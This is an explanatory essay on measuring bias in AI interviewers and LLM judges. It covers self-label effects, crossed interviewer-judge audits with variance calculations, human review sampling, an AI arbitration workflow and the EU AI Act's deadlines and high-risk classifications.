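In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten LLMs repeatedly picked 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then rated all the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. When the analysis excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, and adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, the models' preference for their own selections was 0.003 points, which is practically zero.

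The researchers then told the judges whose work they were rating, sometimes falsely. The judges rated work labelled "your own selection" 0.43 points higher than work labelled "another language model", and whether the label was true made no measurable difference. All ten judges shifted in this direction. When the researchers repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall ratings by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility ratings.

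The two results are compatible if models favour writing that resembles their own and also respond to being told that a piece of work is theirs. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the tasks also differed in other ways. No doctors ranked the medical answers, so some models may have been right to prefer their own.

Neither experiment involved judging a person. A candidate's answer isn't the model's work, so these results give no direct reason to expect the model that asked a question to overrate the reply. They matter more in three particular situations:

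- **The candidate secretly uses an LLM.** If it is the same model as the judge, the judge is rating its own writing, much as in the medical experiment.
- **The candidate repeats the interviewer's hint.** The answer then contains some of the model's own wording. Neither experiment tested whether a few borrowed phrases are enough to raise a score.
- **The model checks its own interview for leading questions.** This is the closest match, because the judges in the consultations rated only the doctor's side of the conversation.

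To check the questions, a developer should use a model from another company, as Ivey and colleagues did in *InterviewPlayground*. Another model from the same company may not be different enough. Ansari and colleagues found that models ranked answers from their own company's models 1.27 places higher than outside judges did, although this figure includes each model's preference for its own answers.

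Using a different model to score the person is a sensible precaution, but the Illinois audit suggests that a fresh reading matters more. The prompt for a second reading should also not describe earlier marks as the model's own, because a label alone moved the ratings so much.

An employer that ranks candidates should look for bias in the rankings as well as in the scores. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own medical answers 0.75 points lower, on a five-point scale, than the other judges did. It still ranked them 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, because it marked the other answers down by even more.

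### What a human decision-maker has to see

A person who makes the final decision can only correct mistakes they can see, and most recruiters at micro1 saw little beyond the AI's report. Reviewers need the questions as well as the answers, and they should write down their own judgement before they see the system's score.

Doing this for everyone would remove most of the savings. A cheaper plan is to review every case in which two AI readings disagree, plus a random sample of the rest. Suppose a system interviews 1,000 people and the two readings disagree about 200 of them. Reviewing those and 5% of the other 800 would take 240 reviews, or 60 hours at 15 minutes each.

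The random sample adds only 40 reviews, but it is the one part of the plan that can find errors both reads share. If the reviewers find 4 wrong scores among the 40, the best estimate is that 80 of the 800 unflagged people have wrong scores, though with so small a sample the true number could be anywhere from about 30 to 185. An organisation that reviews only disagreements would miss all of these errors.

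A human reviewer who works from the transcript is limited to the questions the AI asked. Reviewers should therefore be able to order a new interview, or at least ask the person a question the AI missed, as well as change the score.

### Letting the person correct the record

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit organisation that administers disputes outside the courts, gives people a chance to correct an AI before it reaches a conclusion. It launched its AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties that involve documents but no live witnesses. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes four steps:

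1. The parties submit their claims and evidence.
2. The AI summarises the submissions, and the parties confirm that the summaries are accurate.
3. The AI analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts a decision with references to the record.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the final decision.

Both parties must agree to use the system. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) calls them the "first level of human oversight". They correct the summary without seeing the AI's draft decision, which limits their power to object but also prevents them from adjusting their corrections to the result. An interview system could do the same by showing people a summary of their answers to correct before it gives them a score.

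The association reports that early tests resolved disputes 20–25% faster and at least 35% more cheaply. Neither announcement gives the share of summaries the parties corrected or the share of drafts the arbitrator changed, which would show whether these checks have much effect.

The comparison with interviews is limited because this arbitrator decides disputes from documents. Each side writes its own submission, so the AI cannot add content to the evidence by asking a leading question. In an interview, a person could confirm an accurate summary of an answer that the question had suggested, as would a witness who remembers the robbers' car only after a leading question mentioned it.

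The summary should therefore show each question beside its answer and let the person comment on both. An applicant could then write "I was guessing", "I misunderstood the question" or "You never asked about my second job". The transcript doesn't contain this information, and the person can add it in a few minutes.

A strategic candidate could use the same opportunity to add a better answer, perhaps with an LLM's help. The system should keep the original answer and the correction side by side, and the judge should give less weight to new content than to a clarification of what the person already said.

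### An audit that crosses interviewers with judges

None of these designs shows how much a score depends on who asked the questions. To measure that, an auditor has to have different interviewers question the same people and different judges score every transcript. In the simplest version, a score has three parts:

score = the person + the interviewer's effect on that person + judging error

The second part covers, for example, an interviewer whose style helps talkative people perform well but makes shy people perform badly. Variance measures how widely numbers spread around their average. Suppose the person accounts for 0.50 of the variance in scores, the interviewer's effect on that person for 0.20, and judging for 0.10, for a total of 0.80.

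When two judges score the same transcript, the interviewer's effect is already in the text, and both judges pick it up. The correlation between their scores is

(0.50 + 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.875.

When two interviewers question the same person and a different judge scores each transcript, only the person is the same in both. The correlation is

0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625.

A developer who reports the first figure will seem to have a very reliable system, but the second figure matters more to the person being interviewed. If scores follow a bell curve and the top half pass, two judges of one transcript reach the same verdict for about 84% of people. With two different interviewers, the verdicts match for about 71%, so nearly three people in ten would have had a different result with a different interviewer.

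The same numbers show where extra effort pays off:

| Interviews per person | Judges per transcript | Reliability of the average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.68 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.81 |

One more interview helps more than any number of extra judges. The advantage may be larger in practice, because the table is for judges who make independent mistakes, and LLM judges often make the same ones.

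An auditor would not know the three variances in advance and would have to calculate them from the correlations. If the total variance is 0.80 and different judges' scores for the same transcript correlate at 0.875, those scores share a variance of 0.70. Scores that correlate at 0.625 across interviews share 0.50. The difference of 0.20 comes from the interview, and the remaining 0.10 comes from judging.

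A suitable audit could recruit 100 volunteers who resemble the real candidates and interview each of them twice, with the two interviews in random order. At 25 minutes per interview, the volunteers would spend about 83 hours in total. At the Illinois exam's cost of $0.27 per attempt, the AI would cost only about $54 for all 200 interviews. Even with 100 people, a measured correlation of 0.625 would be consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.49 to 0.73, so a smaller audit would give only a rough answer.

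Some of the 0.20 may come from the change of day rather than the interviewer, because people have good and bad days and learn from the first interview. To separate these effects, some volunteers should have the same interviewer twice. If their two scores correlate at 0.75 when different judges score them, the scores share 0.60 of the variance, so half of the 0.20 comes from the interviewer and half from the change of day.

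The choice of interviewers matters even more, because two copies of the same model with the same prompt would share most of their habits, and the calculation would attribute the effects of those habits to the person being interviewed. If both copies always confuse people who speak slowly, those people get low scores twice and the system looks reliable. At least one interviewer should be a different model or, better, a trained person.

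Correlations also don't change when an interviewer is equally hard on everyone, so the auditor should compare average scores too, especially if the system has a fixed pass mark.

### Giving the interviewer false information

A crossed audit can show that the interviewer affects the scores without showing why. To test whether an early opinion is the cause, an auditor can give the system a false note, such as "an earlier screening rated this candidate as weak", in a random half of the interviews. The two groups of people are alike on average, so any difference in their scores larger than chance would produce comes from the note.

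A judge that never sees the note should also score the transcripts. Suppose both judges give an average of 6.0 out of 10 when there is no note. With the note, the system's own average falls to 5.2, while the uninformed judge gives the same transcripts 5.7. The note has then lowered the scores by 0.3 points by changing the conversation, perhaps because the interviewer asked harder questions or stopped sooner. The other 0.5 points come from the system's judge relying on the note, and having the uninformed judge rescore the transcripts would correct only this part.

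The experiment by Chae and colleagues suggests the test is worth running, because a false label moved the ratings as much as a true one. But their judges rated finished work without asking questions, so only full interviews can show how a false note changes the conversation.

The test misses any fault that the note doesn't trigger. An interviewer that gives hints to everyone, or misunderstands a particular accent, may do so equally in both groups. Some systems also receive no information about the person in advance. An auditor can instead have some simulated candidates answer the first question well and others badly, give them all the same knowledge for the later questions, and compare only the scores for those later answers.

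Simulated candidates make the test easier to run, but they may not become nervous or defensive as people do. Challen and Zilles also had to use an older model, GPT-4o, for their simulated students, because the newer model's safety filters rejected some of the adversarial roles. With real volunteers, detecting a shift of 0.3 standard deviations takes about 175 people in each group. At 25 minutes each, the interviews would take roughly 146 hours in total.

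Nobody should run this test on real applicants, because a false note could lead to someone being denied a job or a visa. An organisation could instead withhold true information. For example, it could hide the résumé from the interviewer in a random half of the interviews and see whether people with weak résumés score better when it is hidden.

### Deleting what the interviewer supplied

The other test measures how much credit people get for content that came from the interviewer. The auditor deletes that content from the transcript and has the same judge score what remains.

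In the database example, suppose the interviewer asks "Would an index help?" and the candidate replies, "Yes, an index would help, because the database wouldn't have to read every row." The auditor deletes the question and "Yes, an index would help," which only repeats it, but keeps the reason because the candidate supplied it. Deleting only the question would be a mistake because the candidate would then seem to have suggested an index unprompted, and the score might rise.

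If the rubric gives no credit for repeating the interviewer, deleting the repetitions should not change the score. Any fall in the score estimates how much credit the judge gave by mistake. Some of the fall could come from the gaps left in the text, so the auditor should also score another copy with a similar amount of unimportant material deleted.

The closest existing evidence is the "prompted knower" from the Illinois exam, whose grade fell by two levels on a second read. Nobody deleted the hints, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the hints and how much from stricter reading in general. The deletion test could separate the two effects.

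The test works best on hints that supply words. It can easily miss a question that leads a person to an idea without stating it, like the one that prompted Maya in NYU's sample exam. It also can't supply an answer to a question nobody asked, or remove a defensive tone or a false memory that the interviewer caused. A lower score after deletion means only that this transcript doesn't demonstrate the knowledge, not that the person lacked it.

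Scoring an edited transcript takes one model call and would probably cost only a few cents. Deciding what to delete takes the most work. An LLM can suggest passages, but a person should check them, which would take about eight hours for 50 transcripts at ten minutes each.

The system needs repeated testing because any change to the model or its prompt can change how strict it is. Challen and Zilles recommend running the simulated students before every change goes live and auditing real conversations at intervals. When an audit finds a new fault, the developer adds a simulated student that reproduces it. The crossed audit is too expensive to repeat for every small change, but a new model is a good reason to run it again.

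### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act treats many AI systems in hiring, education and migration as high-risk, but most of the duties for these systems don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed several dates in July 2026. As of December 2026, these are the most relevant ones:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, including the one on inferring people's emotions at work or in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons |
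| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI |
| 2 December 2027 | The main duties for high-risk systems in hiring, education and migration |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) confirms that the duty to disclose AI was not postponed and that the high-risk duties still include risk management, data governance and human oversight. *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (The Brussels Times, 2026) gives August 2026 as the start of the hiring rules, but the new regulation had already moved that date.

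The high-risk duties will apply to a system that was on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date, though public authorities have a separate deadline. An employer's existing AI interviewer could therefore stay outside these duties for years. The regulation doesn't specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change, although doing so can alter every score.

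The European Commission has published examples of systems that will and won't count as high-risk:

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Scoring applicants' written or spoken answers to decide who gets an interview | Scheduling interviews |
| Education | Grading exams that count towards a final evaluation | Preparing questions that an educator can use to assess a student's readiness for a course |
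| Migration | Giving an officer signals about whether a traveller or applicant is credible | Transcribing interviews or summarising them neutrally |

For the most part, adding a human reviewer doesn't change whether a system is classified as high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment* gives the example of a background-check tool that counts as high-risk even though a caseworker formally reviews each file, because in practice its output heavily influences who advances. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's account of draft guidelines, says the Commission takes the same view of human involvement in general. An AI interviewer like micro1's or Eightfold's would almost certainly be high-risk in Europe, since it rates answers for recruiters.

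Under the education rules, whether a tool is high-risk depends on how a school uses its results. According to the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a tool that gives students feedback during a course is also high-risk if teachers use its reports to help set final grades. The Illinois software would be high-risk if a European university used it for real grades.

The Act would classify a lie detector like iBorderCtrl as high-risk, but would not ban it just for being a lie detector. The Act's list of high-risk uses, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, includes "polygraphs or similar tools" for public authorities. The ban on inferring emotions covers workplaces and education, not borders.

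The Act allows one system to both question a person and judge the answers, as long as the system meets the Act's other duties. It has no rule like the American one that keeps an agency's investigators from helping to decide their own cases. A human overseer could satisfy the Act without hearing any new answers from the person.

The classification also depends more on judging than on asking. A tool that only prepares questions for an educator is exempt, because the educator still makes the assessment. The hiring examples don't make clear how to classify a system like the one in the Philippines, which conducted whole interviews but left the rating to recruiters. Its developer could argue that it only prepares material for a human decision, but a system that chooses the follow-up questions also determines much of what the recruiter can learn about the applicant.

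In one migration example from the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a tool that highlights word-for-word differences between an applicant's statements is exempt from the high-risk rules. It loses the exemption if it assesses the applicant's credibility or recommends follow-up questions. Recommending questions is enough to bring the tool under the rules, even if it never gives a score.

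Technical standards will fill in much of the detail, and developers who follow them will be presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only the quality management standard for high-risk systems was ready. The remaining standards could still include a test of how much a score depends on the interviewer, which the Act does not spell out.
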